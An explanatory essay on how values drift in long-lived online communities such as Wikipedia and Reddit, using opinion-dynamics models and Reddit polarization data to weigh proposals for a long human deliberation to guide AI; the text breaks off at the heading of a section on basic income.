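# How values change in long-lived online communities, and what this means for deliberation meant to guide AI

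## What would a long deliberation before AI acts look like, and why study online communities?

Wikis and web forums are websites written by their users. Some have lasted ten or twenty years, and in that time their members have changed their minds about how members should behave, what is worth writing about and who gets to decide. Sociologists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied these changes closely, partly because almost everything members do there leaves a dated written record.

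Several philosophers and AI researchers have proposed that before powerful AI systems do anything irreversible, people should spend years, or even thousands of years, working out what they want with AI's help, and that the AI should then act on the answer. They hope that people who keep talking will mostly come to hold better values. Wikis and forums are worth studying because their members talked for years with nobody steering the result and left a record of what everyone said, which few other groups in history have done.

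From here on, a community's values are what it treats as good, permitted or worth pursuing. Value change is a change in these, as distinct from beliefs about facts. For example, the editors of an encyclopedia change their values when they decide that articles about living people need stricter sourcing than articles about battles, but not when they learn that a battle took place in 1643 rather than 1642. A community is unguided if nobody outside or above it steers it toward a chosen outcome, even if it has its own rules and moderators.

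### The proposals

In the oldest of the proposals, an AI would predict where a discussion would lead, without the discussion taking place. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and a helper who knew the facts would see that. The AI would similarly model every living person and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together". To meet that last condition, the AI would have to predict how people influence one another, including the social forces that make them kinder, rather than what each person would become alone.

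Three quantities would limit how far the AI relies on the forecast. Spread is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are, muddle is how far they contradict themselves, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI would act where many people's predicted wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and it would need more agreement to push humanity toward a particular future than to rule one out. A strong, clear wish among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%, so Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote. If the wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the attempt should fail visibly and do no harm.

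Yudkowsky set no length of time. In the same document, he treated the rules about agreement as provisional because he wanted the AI's first answer to be able to rewrite or scrap the whole procedure. He also doubted his own central premise. He wrote that extrapolation seeks out the light in human nature, then added, "I think. I'm not sure about this part." He accepted that different starting designs might settle at different endpoints, as long as each was a good place to live.

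Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a deliberation that starts with one person. He built on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what to value instead of a list of values. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano described a hypothetical brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person would, in an environment with a computer of unlimited power and as much time as it likes. The person would probably begin by making the environment pleasant, and might then create a community to help, made up of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people drawn from simulated worlds like Earth. In the end the process outputs a number, and the real AI tries to make that number as high as possible. Because the person decides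 how the number depends on what the AI does, they can direct the AI in detail, for instance by rewarding it for replacing itself with a better-designed successor. The real AI doesn't have to run this process, only reason about what its output would be.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, claimed only that, to his knowledge, nobody before him had precisely stated a goal that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not call his proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Readers still had many objections. One thought the process might be chaotic, since early choices about the environment would shape every later choice. Another pointed out that the lone founder would have the difficult job of building a whole society, keeping it productive, and preventing its values and their own from drifting over an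 enormous span of time. Christiano granted part of this, acknowledging that someone who discovers that they exist only in a hypothetical situation might well change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

In a later exchange, *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano said the important part of the idea was seeing what a person would actually do in a "favorable" environment. The idea therefore depends heavily on which environments are favourable to thinking about values for a very long time. That is at least partly an empirical question, and real communities can offer some evidence on it. Christiano has since moved toward versions closer to real communities, in which the people doing the judging live recognisable lives in the real world while their AI protects them.

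In the best-known proposal, living people would do the deliberating. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, described this "long reflection" to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to nearly zero. Then, before settling other stars or committing civilisation to any one plan, perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. MacAskill accepts the delay because 10,000 years is a tiny fraction of the billions of years humanity may last. He wants the debate because even people who thought hard about ethics have made serious moral mistakes. Kant ranked races by moral worth and Aristotle defended slavery, so people today have probably made mistakes of the same size.

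Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, made the fullest public statement of the idea in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord wants humanity first to escape the present period of danger and reach what he calls existential security, and only then to work out what kind of future would be best. *For A Deep Reflection* opens by quoting Ord on people who are at last able to "reflect upon what we truly desire".

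*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews that describe AI's role in this more clearly. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to find out what is right and then do it. He preferred AI systems that do moral philosophy alongside people, offering arguments and perhaps creating new kinds of moral experience, while people keep the judgment about right and wrong or hand it over gradually over a very long period. In the same interview, he extended the timetable to a million years. He said little about how the debate would be organised and wished that others would work on it.

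In January 2026 MacAskill placed the long reflection within a broader idea, viatopia, a name he coined to mean "by way of this place". A viatopia is an intermediate state of society from which people are likely to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. It has no fixed length and need not include a formal period of debate. What AI does would follow from that society's own decisions. MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia would need includes very low risk of catastrophe, many options still open, people able and willing to reflect on their values, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. The list also includes collective deliberation designed so that better arguments win out over time, an outcome the other proposals mostly take for granted.

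Many people might accept the outcome of a process like these even if they disagreed with it. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 American adults, recruited online, in 2022. More than 80% thought it unlikely that they would change their minds on a given moral question in the next ten years. Yet when asked to imagine a wiser, better-educated society that settled policy by democracy, expert debate, long thought or one of four other methods, they agreed on average that most of the methods would produce good policy. When told to suppose that this society had rejected their view on abortion, they still agreed on average for every method except asking friends and family. These results should be discounted somewhat, because people tend to agree with statements in surveys and most of these respondents expected the wiser society to move toward their own view.

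### Whether reasoning holds up without competition

The sharpest disagreement about this took place in 2021, in the comments under an essay by Christiano. He divided what people do into deliberation, which is thinking and talking about what they want, and competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people toward whatever beliefs help them win. Christiano proposed letting AI systems handle the competition so that their owners could deliberate safely at their own speed. He had in mind ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, which is close to the age of Wikipedia and far shorter than 10,000 years.

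Christiano was uneasy about his own plan because it would remove competitive pressure. Normally, a community with bad habits of reasoning loses influence to communities with better ones. Without that pressure, the only remedy is to wait for its members to correct those habits themselves.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these problems for many years, thought they might never do so. He argues that today's norms of good reasoning grew largely out of the European Enlightenment. They spread because the societies that held them conquered others, or because others adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Within a society, people also hold beliefs partly to show that they are clever or loyal, and beliefs held for that reason change as fashions do, without getting better. This is drift, meaning value change that comes from chance, fashion or shifting membership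 rather than from better reasons or evidence. In the past, groups that happened to drift toward effective norms outcompeted the rest. Wei Dai saw nothing that would correct harmful drift once that competition stops. He thought new technology could make things worse without anyone intending it, as cable news and social media already had.

He estimated that failures of deliberation might easily destroy more than half of all the value the future could hold. People might never recover from their errors, or they might fall for bad ideas and then ask their AI to fix those ideas in place permanently. That last step is lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions so that later people cannot change them.

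Christiano saw little empirical support for lasting backsliding. He thought that many scenarios in which a society slides back a long way depend on violence or insecure property, both of which his plan would remove. He guessed that 10% of the future's value would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and that competition might prevent about half of these. Another 10% would be lost to "hard" failures, most of which competition would not affect. Among the easy failures, he worried more about people locking in a poor view too early than about conversations going wrong, and he leaned toward restricting some of the binding commitments that AI will make possible. He still considered the whole problem about as important as AI alignment, with far less work going into it.

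Wei Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent backsliding, since nobody can observe the distant future, but he gave recent examples of people reasoning badly. In local policy discussions, he said, people judged arguments by the race or sex of whoever made them. Friends he had thought sensible became certain that the 2020 election was stolen and could not be talked out of it. He asked Christiano what mechanism was supposed to help people recover.

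That was a fair question, and anecdotes from one country over a few years cannot settle it. All the percentages are guesses, but the disagreement behind them is about what happens to a group's norms when its members are fairly safe, have little of material value at stake in their arguments, and keep talking. We can observe that, at least on a small scale.

### Wikipedia and Reddit as evidence

Online communities come closer to those conditions than most groups do. The older ones have lasted as long as the deliberation Christiano imagined. Researchers can use their archives to find the week a rule appeared and read the argument that produced it, without relying on members' memories. Members join voluntarily and can leave at any time. Hardly anyone earns a living there, so members compete mainly for standing with one another. Wei Dai expects this pursuit of standing to corrupt discussion once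 material competition is gone. Outsiders usually do little to direct these communities.

Online communities are far from a perfect model of a long deliberation. They compete for members, so they still face some of the pressure that Wei Dai credits with keeping people honest. Their members also live in a wider society and bring its fashions with them. None of the big sites set out to discover what is ultimately of value. Researchers mostly study communities that survived, which probably makes online communities look better than they are.

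Wikipedia opened in January 2001 as an encyclopedia that anyone could edit. Every article has a history page that keeps earlier versions, with the date and author of each change, and a talk page where editors argue about the text. They settle most disputes by what they call consensus, which is supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes. In these arguments they appeal to written policies that editors drafted, such as neutrality and the need for published sources. Some experienced editors become administrators, who can block users and protect pages from editing. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the servers, rarely decides what an article should contain. Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions. Each has its own editors and, to a large extent, its own rules, so the editions are fairly close to repeated runs of the same project.

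Reddit, which dates from 2005, is better understood as many separate forums than as one community. Since 2008 users have been able to start their own subreddits, each with its own subject, rules and volunteer moderators, who remove posts and ban people. Most subreddits don't elect their moderators. The founder starts as the most senior moderator and can dismiss the others. Readers vote each post and comment up or down, and the votes largely determine what other readers see, so a member learns within hours what the group approves of. The company that runs Reddit also sets site-wide rules, has commercial interests and has closed whole subreddits, so Reddit is guided from above more than Wikipedia is. Its record is also less complete than Wikipedia's, because users and moderators delete posts and comments. In 2023 the company also cut back the bulk access to data that many researchers had relied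 on.

Communities like these can go wrong through polarization and capture as well as drift. In polarization, people move toward opposed camps until few are left between them, which can happen even when every member argues in good faith. In capture, a small organised group takes over a community's decision-making and uses it for its own ends. A captured community may look calm from outside, with clear rules and little open dissent, which is one reason agreement alone is poor evidence that a group has reasoned well.

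### Telling improvement from drift

Anyone who judges a new norm to be better than the old one is using their own values, which may also have drifted. Three tests partly avoid this problem because a researcher can apply them without already knowing which norm is better, though each test can give the wrong result.

A change passes the reasons test if people made it in response to reasons or evidence. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* distinguishes valid arguments from arguments that merely change minds, and gives an extreme example of the latter: a rotating spiral that hacks the brain of whoever looks at it. If a wiki tightens its sourcing rule after a run of false stories, and the people who wanted the tighter rule answer the objections to it, the change passes. It fails if the rule changed because the objectors had grown tired and left. People are good at finding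 reasons afterwards for what they already wanted, so the most informative cases are those in which the evidence later reversed, and a researcher can check whether the norm reversed too.

The endorsement test asks whether earlier members would approve of the change if they knew what later members know. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by distance. At short distance, a person agrees as soon as someone explains; at medium distance, they need long education and argument first; at long distance, they find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky also saw the danger of letting people from the past veto change. He suggested that if Americans of 1800 were shown the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would recoil at interracial marriage. A shocked first reaction therefore counts for little in this test. In a real community, earlier members can be hard to find. Those who stayed are easy to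 ask, but they are also the most likely to have approved of what happened, so the parting messages of those who quit are worth reading too.

The convergence test is whether independent groups arrive at the same change. MichaelA quotes MacAskill as hoping that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and admitting that if they did not, he would grow more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill have since argued that such convergence is far from assured. Wikipedia's language editions and rival subreddits on the same subject make the test possible on a small scale, but it is hard to establish that the groups are independent. Two editions that share bilingual editors, software and news can adopt the same rule in the same year simply because the idea was popular at the time. That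 explanation is much less likely if two groups reached the rule separately, after different arguments.

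## What do models of opinion change predict for a group that talks for years?

Wei Dai and Christiano disagreed about where a group's views end up if its members just keep talking. Sociologists and mathematicians have studied a simplified version of that problem since the 1950s. They represent each member's opinion as a number, say 0 for "delete every article on minor celebrities" and 1 for "keep them all". They choose a rule for how members adjust their opinions in response to one another, and work out what happens when the group applies it repeatedly. Hegselmann and Krause's 2002 paper *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* puts the best-known rules in a single notation, which makes them easy to compare.

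### Three models and where they lead

In the oldest model, usually named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, members average. Each round, every member replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, their own included. If x(t) is the list of opinions in round t, and W is a table in which the entry w_ij is the weight member i gives to member j, the rule is

x(t+1) = W x(t)

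Each member's weights add up to 1 and never change. The group reaches consensus if, after enough rounds, every two members are listening, directly or through others, to some member in common. Most groups whose members all talk to one another meet that condition. If a group consists of parts that ignore each other, each part usually reaches its own consensus.

Hegselmann and Krause also looked at members whose positions harden over time, which seems likely in a group that talks for years. In their example, one member never listens and the other listens less each round. If the weight the second member gives to the first's opinion falls as 1/t, where t is the round number, the second still converges to the first's opinion, but if it falls as 1/t², the second moves only halfway. A group can therefore reach consensus even if its members harden considerably, as long as they harden slowly.

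In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson pointed out that a very broad class of these models ended in universal agreement, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the lasting splits that researchers saw in real towns.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's answer was that people stay partly attached to the view they started with. Member i gives a fixed weight g_i, between 0 and 1, to their own starting opinion and averages with the rest:

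x_i(t+1) = g_i x_i(0) + (1 − g_i) × [w_i1 x_1(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)]

When members stay attached to their starting views, opinions still settle, but usually at different values. In an example that Hegselmann and Krause repeat, four members start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. With the same weights and no such attachment, all four would end at 75, because the others all listen to the third member, who listens to nobody and so never moves.

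Hegselmann and Krause's own model, bounded confidence, assumes that people listen only to views close to their own. Member i takes a plain average of all the opinions within a distance ε of theirs:

x_i(t+1) = the average of x_j(t) over every j for whom |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

Suppose five members start with opinions at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. If ε is 0.15, they form two clusters within two rounds, at 0.1 and 0.75, and the clusters never influence each other. If ε is 0.55, the members at 0.2 and 0.7 can influence each other, so the two sides move closer and all five agree on about 0.35 by the third round.

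In Hegselmann and Krause's model of opinion change, widening the range of views that people will listen to (ε) can leave a group more divided. They thought in 2002 that outcomes changed smoothly as ε grew, but Hegselmann (2023) says in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* that they were wrong and that the changes are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". Even in a model this simple, nobody could safely forecast the outcome of a long discussion from a rough idea of how open-minded its members are.

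### Who decides the consensus

The consensus in a DeGroot group depends on the weights members give one another's opinions, so it can differ from the average starting opinion. Suppose three members start at 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 1/3. The first gives a weight of 0.8 to their own opinion and 0.1 to each of the others. The second and third each give 0.6 to their own opinion, 0.4 to the first member's and none to each other's. After one round the opinions are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, and after two they are 0.72, 0.56 and 0.56. The gap between the first member and the others shrinks by 60% each round, and all three opinions converge to 2/3.

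To see why, give each member a share of long-run influence, π_1, π_2 and π_3, adding up to 1. Members have influence to the extent that influential people listen to them, so the shares must satisfy π = πW. For the first member this means

π_1 = 0.8 π_1 + 0.4 π_2 + 0.4 π_3

so π_1 is twice the other two shares put together, or 2/3. The other members have 1/6 each. The consensus is the average of the starting opinions weighted by these shares, which here is 2/3 × 1. There is another way to picture the shares, which *Random walks and diffusion on networks* (2016) sets out. Imagine a token that passes at random from each member to someone they listen to, with the weights as probabilities. In the long run, the fraction of time the token spends with a member equals that member's influence.

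The consensus gives more weight to members with more influence over the group, whether or not they are right. If the second member had started at 1 instead, the group would have settled at 1/6.

Averaging can still work well when there is a true answer and each member starts with an independent, imperfect estimate of it. According to *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), Golub and Jackson proved in 2010 that a large group of averagers then gets very close to the truth, provided no member is too prominent. But if everyone has inherited the same prejudice, their errors are not independent, and averaging preserves the prejudice.

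### Drift as a random walk

People also change their minds for reasons that have little to do with the discussion, such as a bad mood or a striking anecdote. *Multi-group connectivity structures and their implications* (2019) adds such shocks to the DeGroot rule:

x(t+1) = W x(t) + e(t)

where e(t) is a list of random numbers, one for each member, that average zero over time. The members stay close together but never agree exactly.

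Meanwhile the view they share moves. Call the influence-weighted average of everyone's opinions the group view, m(t). Because π = πW, averaging leaves the group view where it was, and only the shocks change it:

m(t+1) = m(t) + π_1 e_1(t) + π_2 e_2(t) + π_3 e_3(t)

This is a random walk, because each round adds a random step to the group view and nothing pulls it back. If the shocks are independent and each has variance s², every round increases the variance of the group view by s² times the sum of the squared influences. For the three members above, that sum is 4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36, so the variance grows by 0.5 s² a round. With equal influence, it would grow by 0.33 s². After 100 rounds, the group view would typically be about 7.1 s from where it began with the unequal influences and 5.8 s with equal ones. To its members, either group would seem to be in steady agreement the whole time.

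The difference is much bigger in a large community. If 1,000 members have equal influence, their shocks mostly cancel and the variance grows by 0.001 s² a round. If one of them has half the influence and the other 999 share the rest, it grows by about 0.25 s² a round, 250 times as fast. The community then follows one person's random changes of mind, because nobody else has enough weight to offset them. This is relevant to old wikis, where a few long-serving members often hold the power.

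Geneticists see the same effect in small breeding populations. A gene variant that neither helps nor harms an animal becomes more common or rarer by chance, because each generation inherits a random sample of its parents' genes. Chance matters more when fewer animals breed, or when a few of them produce most of the offspring. By the standard formula, a herd of one bull and 99 cows drifts about as fast as a herd of two bulls and two cows. The matching "effective size" of a DeGroot group is 1 divided by the sum of the squared influences, which for the three members above is 2. The comparison fails in the long run, because a gene variant can die out for good, whereas an opinion in this model can always return.

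The calculation depends heavily on the shocks being independent. Sharing influence equally helps independent shocks to individual members average out. But a shock that hits everyone equally, such as a fashion in the wider society, moves the group view by its full amount, however evenly members share influence.

Drift also has no limit when nothing corrects the group. Suppose that each round moved every member just 1% of the way toward a fixed point, such as a well-supported answer. The variance of the group view would then stop growing, and the three members' shared view would typically stay about 5 s from that point however long they talked. Even a weak correcting force is therefore enough to contain drift if it never stops. Much of the dispute between Wei Dai and Christiano is about whether any such force remains once competition has gone. Attachment to starting views, as in Friedkin and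 Johnsen's model, also contains drift, but it ties the group to its original opinions, including the mistaken ones.

### Tests on real discussions

Testing these models on forums is hard because users don't report their opinions as numbers every month. In *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces*, Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi (2020) instead inferred each Reddit user's opinion from which subreddits the person posted in and whom they replied to. Their data ran from 2008 to 2017 and covered 375 users who had written at least ten comments a month on r/politics in at least half of those months. They used a version of bounded confidence in which people move toward views near their own, ignore those at a middling distance, and move away from very distant ones ("backfire").

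The researchers compared four settings of the model. The one with frequent backfire fitted worst by far, which is some evidence that meeting opponents did not generally drive these users further away from them. The best fit came from a setting in which members accept almost any view and converge on a consensus. A setting in which members accept few views and keep their own fitted almost as well, though it predicts the opposite outcome for a long discussion.

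The inferred opinions may also be unreliable. Users got higher scores in subreddits that the model placed near them, but the correlation between distance and score was only −0.127, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The model placed supporters of Bernie Sanders far from r/The_Donald, as expected. But it also put r/Conservative at the opposite end from r/The_Donald, and r/progressive right beside it, so the axis probably measures something other than political opinion.

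Bounded confidence makes claims about whom people engage with and how they then change. Forum data support the first claim better. Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, studied more than 100,000 users of r/politics over 24 months, using a classifier's scores of how strongly their posts supported or opposed Donald Trump. Users replied to people within a narrower range of opinion than chance would produce, but the effect was modest. In one of the stricter comparisons, 55–58% of users were closer in opinion, on average, to the people they replied to than to people drawn at random from an equally wide range. Chance alone would give about 50%. Some replies were surely hostile, but the data don't show which.

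There is less evidence on whether people then move toward what they hear. *Change my Mind* (Pansanella, Morini and colleagues, 2022) had used the same Reddit data to estimate each user's open-mindedness, meaning how wide a range of views could influence them, and found it fairly stable over time. But Luan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, concluded that it gave only limited support to the averaging rule.

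A model can also look accurate simply because opinions hardly change. Monti and colleagues compared settings of one model with each other, but not with a forecast of no change. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, made that comparison using data from the European Social Survey instead of a forum. They tuned four models, including Hegselmann and Krause's, on earlier rounds of the survey and used them to predict later ones. They chose six questions on which answers had shifted noticeably, such as attitudes to immigration in the UK and trust in the United Nations in Slovenia. No model consistently beat the forecast of no change. During tuning, the models tended to "freeze", meaning that the best settings were those in which people barely influenced each other.

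This failure is serious because the same procedure mostly worked on artificial data that the models had generated. It is somewhat weaker evidence against the models as descriptions of a forum, because the survey interviews different people each round and most of them never talk to one another.

Studies of the 2022 argument about climate change on Twitter report much better fits. *D-MODD* (Achitouv, Chavalarias and Fournier-S'niehotta, 2026) tracked accounts from week to week and found that their positions fluctuated a good deal but tended to return to one of two camps. That looks more like bounded confidence than a DeGroot consensus. *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model* (Achitouv, Chavalarias and Lahoche, 2026) reproduced how accounts changed sides from week to week, using a model that combines social influence with a tendency to keep one's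 current opinion. Few accounts switched in any one week, about 2.5% early in the year and 1.3% in the summer.

Both teams inferred an account's opinion from its retweets. The second team also used retweets to determine who influenced whom, so the method may account for part of the good fit. The first team's method matters more here because each week the team rescaled its map of opinions to keep the average positions of known activists on each side fixed. If a whole camp had drifted together, the map would have shown no change.

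More data would solve only some of these problems. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) reports that the standard estimate of ε becomes accurate as data accumulate, but the estimate of how fast people move toward each other stays biased. Estimating both at once can produce several competing answers. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) explains that estimates of this kind depend on the assumption that the model produced the data, so they can't show that people follow the rule.

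### What the models leave out

The models contain no arguments. If someone posts a decisive objection to a policy, a DeGroot model can represent it only as a shock to some members' opinions or as a change in the weights. The weights may often reflect the quality of members' arguments, because people listen more to those who argue well, but fixed weights give a good arguer as much influence when they are wrong as when they are right. Nobody can apply the reasons test to a simulated group either, because its members have no reasons for their opinions.

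The basic models also leave out evidence, although it is easier to add. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* notes that when members keep receiving new information about a fixed truth, averaging can lead them to it under less demanding conditions than Golub and Jackson's. Evidence then acts as the weak, steady correction described above. This can happen with a question such as whether a newspaper is reliable, because its errors keep coming to light. It is much less clear what would provide that correction for questions about what is good, and a long reflection would mostly be about such questions.

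Finally, the classical models describe an idealised closed community that nobody joins or leaves, as Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) say in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*. Online communities are far from closed. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) found that 70.5% of r/Brexit users were active in only one of 27 periods. In the Twitter climate debate, the average position went from a clear majority accepting climate science in early 2022 to an even split that summer. Of the 114,000 accounts active in the summer period, about 77,000 had not been there in the earlier one, and Achitouv and colleagues classed 60% of these newcomers as climate deniers. Fitting a DeGroot model only to the average would mean attributing all of that movement to people influencing one another.

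## When a forum's views shift, do members change their minds or does the membership change?

The average view in a forum can shift a lot even if hardly any members change their minds. Suppose 40 of a forum's 100 members think people should post under their real names. Over a year, 30 members leave, including 20 of those supporters. Among the 70 who stay, support rises from 20 to 23. Another 30 people join, and only 3 of them support real names. Total support has fallen from 40 to 26, although it rose among the members who stayed.

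Anyone who saw only the totals would probably conclude that discussion had turned people against real names. This matters for the reasons test, because a norm can lose support through turnover even if no member has been persuaded to reject it. Turnover can still reflect reasons if people leave because they find a community's norms indefensible or join because they find them attractive, but a researcher has to show that separately. According to the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson, the losing side of a dispute on Wikipedia often left.

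### Splitting a shift into its parts

The simplest way to split the change is to count endorsers. In the example, members who stayed added 3 endorsers, arrivals added 3 and departures removed 20, for a net fall of 14.

Most studies of forums average over posts instead of people, so members who post more count for more. *AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon* (2026) gives a formula that allows for this. Let r be a member's view (here 1 for an endorser and 0 for anyone else) and w their share of all the posts. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later periods, and a bar marks the average of the two. The change in the forum's average view, R, is then

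R_1 − R_0 = Σ_stay w̄ (r_1 − r_0) + Σ_stay r̄ (w_1 − w_0) + Σ_join w_1 r_1 − Σ_leave w_0 r_0

The four sums cover, in order, stayers who change their views, stayers who post more or less than before, arrivals, and departures. Changes in posting can have a large effect even when nobody joins, leaves or changes their mind. If the original 40 endorsers began to post twice as often as everyone else, their share of posts would rise from 40% to 57%.

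These sums are easy to misread. The arrivals contribute +3 in the example, yet they lowered the percentage of members who supported the norm, because only a tenth of them endorsed it. Departures cut support from 40% of the forum to 29% of those remaining, changes of mind raised it to 33%, and arrivals then lowered it to 26%, a drop of 7 points. Both calculations are correct, but the first counts the supporters among the arrivals, while the second compares the arrivals with the members already there.

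Xu (2026), in *Measuring climate backlash in Twitter and Reddit archives*, applied the formula to Reddit discussions of climate change in the 90 days before and after the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. The share of posts that used words about protests or strikes rose by 4.3 percentage points, and the share of comments by 2.4. The table shows Xu's results beside those for the example forum, in percentage points. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

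| Source of the change | Example forum | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers changing | +3 | +2.42 | +1.08 |
| Stayers posting more or less | 0 | +0.33 | +0.03 |
| Arrivals | +3 | +2.39 | +2.03 |
| Departures | −20 | −1.31 | −0.81 |
| Authors unknown | 0 | +0.48 | +0.07 |
| Total | −14 | +4.30 | +2.41 |

Members who stayed account for more than half of the rise in posts, although only 14% of the earlier authors posted again after the strike. In the comments, members arriving and leaving together contributed slightly more than those who stayed. But Xu counted words, and someone who mocks the strikers can use the same words as someone who joins them. A large strike also gives everyone a reason to mention strikes, whatever they think of them.

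This method can easily go wrong when the data are incomplete. Xu's main archive of Twitter posts about climate ended a month before the strike, so the data included about 3.2 million posts from before the strike and only 5,354 from after it. Only 0.2% of the earlier authors reappeared, which could make it seem that most had left, but Xu drew no conclusion from this because of the gap in the archive.

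Turnover on Reddit is often very fast. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the subreddit's 89,346 posters averaged 1.5 posts each, and that first-time posters wrote about half of each day's posts. People who leave one forum may also join another, as when users moved between misogynist forums.

### Reddit's jump in 2016

The largest study of this problem covers almost all of Reddit. Waller and Anderson (2021), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, used 5.1 billion comments that 34.7 million users made from 2005 to 2018. They asked whether political discussion had moved toward the extremes and, if so, whether individuals had become more extreme or new people had arrived.

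They began by building a community embedding, which gives each of the 10,006 largest subreddits a position in a space of 150 dimensions. They used a version of a program that places words close together if people use them in similar contexts. This version placed subreddits close together if similar sets of people commented in them, regardless of what those people wrote.

To find a left–right direction in this space, Waller and Anderson took two subreddits that differ mainly in partisanship, r/democrats and r/Conservative, and subtracted the position of one from that of the other. An algorithm then found nine more pairs separated by a similar difference, such as r/askhillarysupporters and r/AskTrumpSupporters. If A_i is the position of the left-hand subreddit in pair i, and B_i that of the right-hand one, the partisan direction is the average difference:

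d = (1/10) × [(B_1 − A_1) + … + (B_10 − A_10)]

A subreddit at position c gets the score c · d, which is high if its users resemble those of the right-hand subreddits more than those of the left-hand ones. Waller and Anderson converted each score to z, the number of standard deviations from the average subreddit. As a check, they picked 50 subreddits whose descriptions sided with the left or the right, and the scores separated the two groups almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.92). The scores of city subreddits matched the cities' 2016 votes much more loosely (a correlation of about 0.4).

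Each comment takes the score of the subreddit it appears in. Waller and Anderson measured polarization as the average absolute value of z over all comments in 553 political subreddits. Unlike polarization as defined earlier, this measure rises even if only one camp moves outward.

From 2012 to the end of 2015, the measure stayed between 1.08 and 1.28. It then climbed through 2016 to a peak of 1.86 in November, the month of the US presidential election, and had not returned to its old level when the data ended. The share of political comments in far-left and far-right subreddits rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016.

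To divide the change between new and existing users, Waller and Anderson compared each group with the whole platform a year earlier. If n is the share of comments by new users,

change due to new users = n × (new users' average − last year's average)

change due to existing users = (1 − n) × (existing users' average − last year's average)

and the two add up to the total. A user counts as new for the 12 months after their first comment in a political subreddit, so many "new" users had been on Reddit for years and had only just started talking about politics.

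New users wrote 38% of the political comments on Reddit in 2016. The rise in polarization was 2.17 times what it would have been if they had arrived at the 2015 average, so they account for about 54% of the rise. The difference is smaller when the comparison is with a Reddit that no new users had joined. By the same formulas, if everyone else had behaved the same, the rise would still have been about three quarters of its actual size.

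Existing users also became more polarized. Every cohort, meaning all the users who first commented on politics in a given year, shifted that way during 2016, at almost exactly the same time. In other years, cohorts mostly held steady or became less polarized. How long someone had been on Reddit made no difference to how polarized they were, which is evidence against the idea that people become steadily more extreme the longer they take part.

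Waller and Anderson describe polarization of individuals as rare. Before 2016, between 1.9% and 3.3% of active users moved outward by at least one standard deviation over 12 months, and the figure peaked at 11.3% in November 2016. But the platform's average rose by only 0.6 to 0.8 of a standard deviation, so a user who moved as much as the average would not have counted. Some of the rise attributed to existing users may also not reflect individual change, since it would grow if moderate users left or extreme ones posted more.

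The whole rise in polarization came from the right. Between November 2015 and November 2016, the average in right-wing subreddits went from 2.12 to 3.55, while the left went from 1.60 to 1.57 and the centre from 0.58 to 0.57. The right was also the smallest of the three by number of comments. Large new subreddits such as r/The_Donald emerged in this period, and the newcomers on the right were more extreme than any earlier cohort. *Quantifying social media's social structure*, a later summary by Waller and Anderson, adds that the 2016 cohort became less polarized afterwards but remained above the older ones. The people who arrived in 2017 and 2018 fell in between, so the 2016 cohort remained the most polarized for at least two years.

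The timing suggests that the change came from the election, a shared shock in the terms of the random-walk model, rather than from conclusions Reddit's users had reached by talking to one another.

The method infers people's leanings from where they post, so it misses anything that happens inside a subreddit. A user who goes to r/The_Donald to argue with its members counts as right-wing there. Someone whose views slowly change over five years in r/politics doesn't appear to move. Each subreddit also has one fixed score for all 14 years, so if all its members drifted together, the measure would show no change. The rescaled map of the Twitter climate debate couldn't show a shared drift either. Finally, the method counts someone who uses separate accounts for controversial subreddits as several people, some of whom look like newcomers.

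### What people said about basic income

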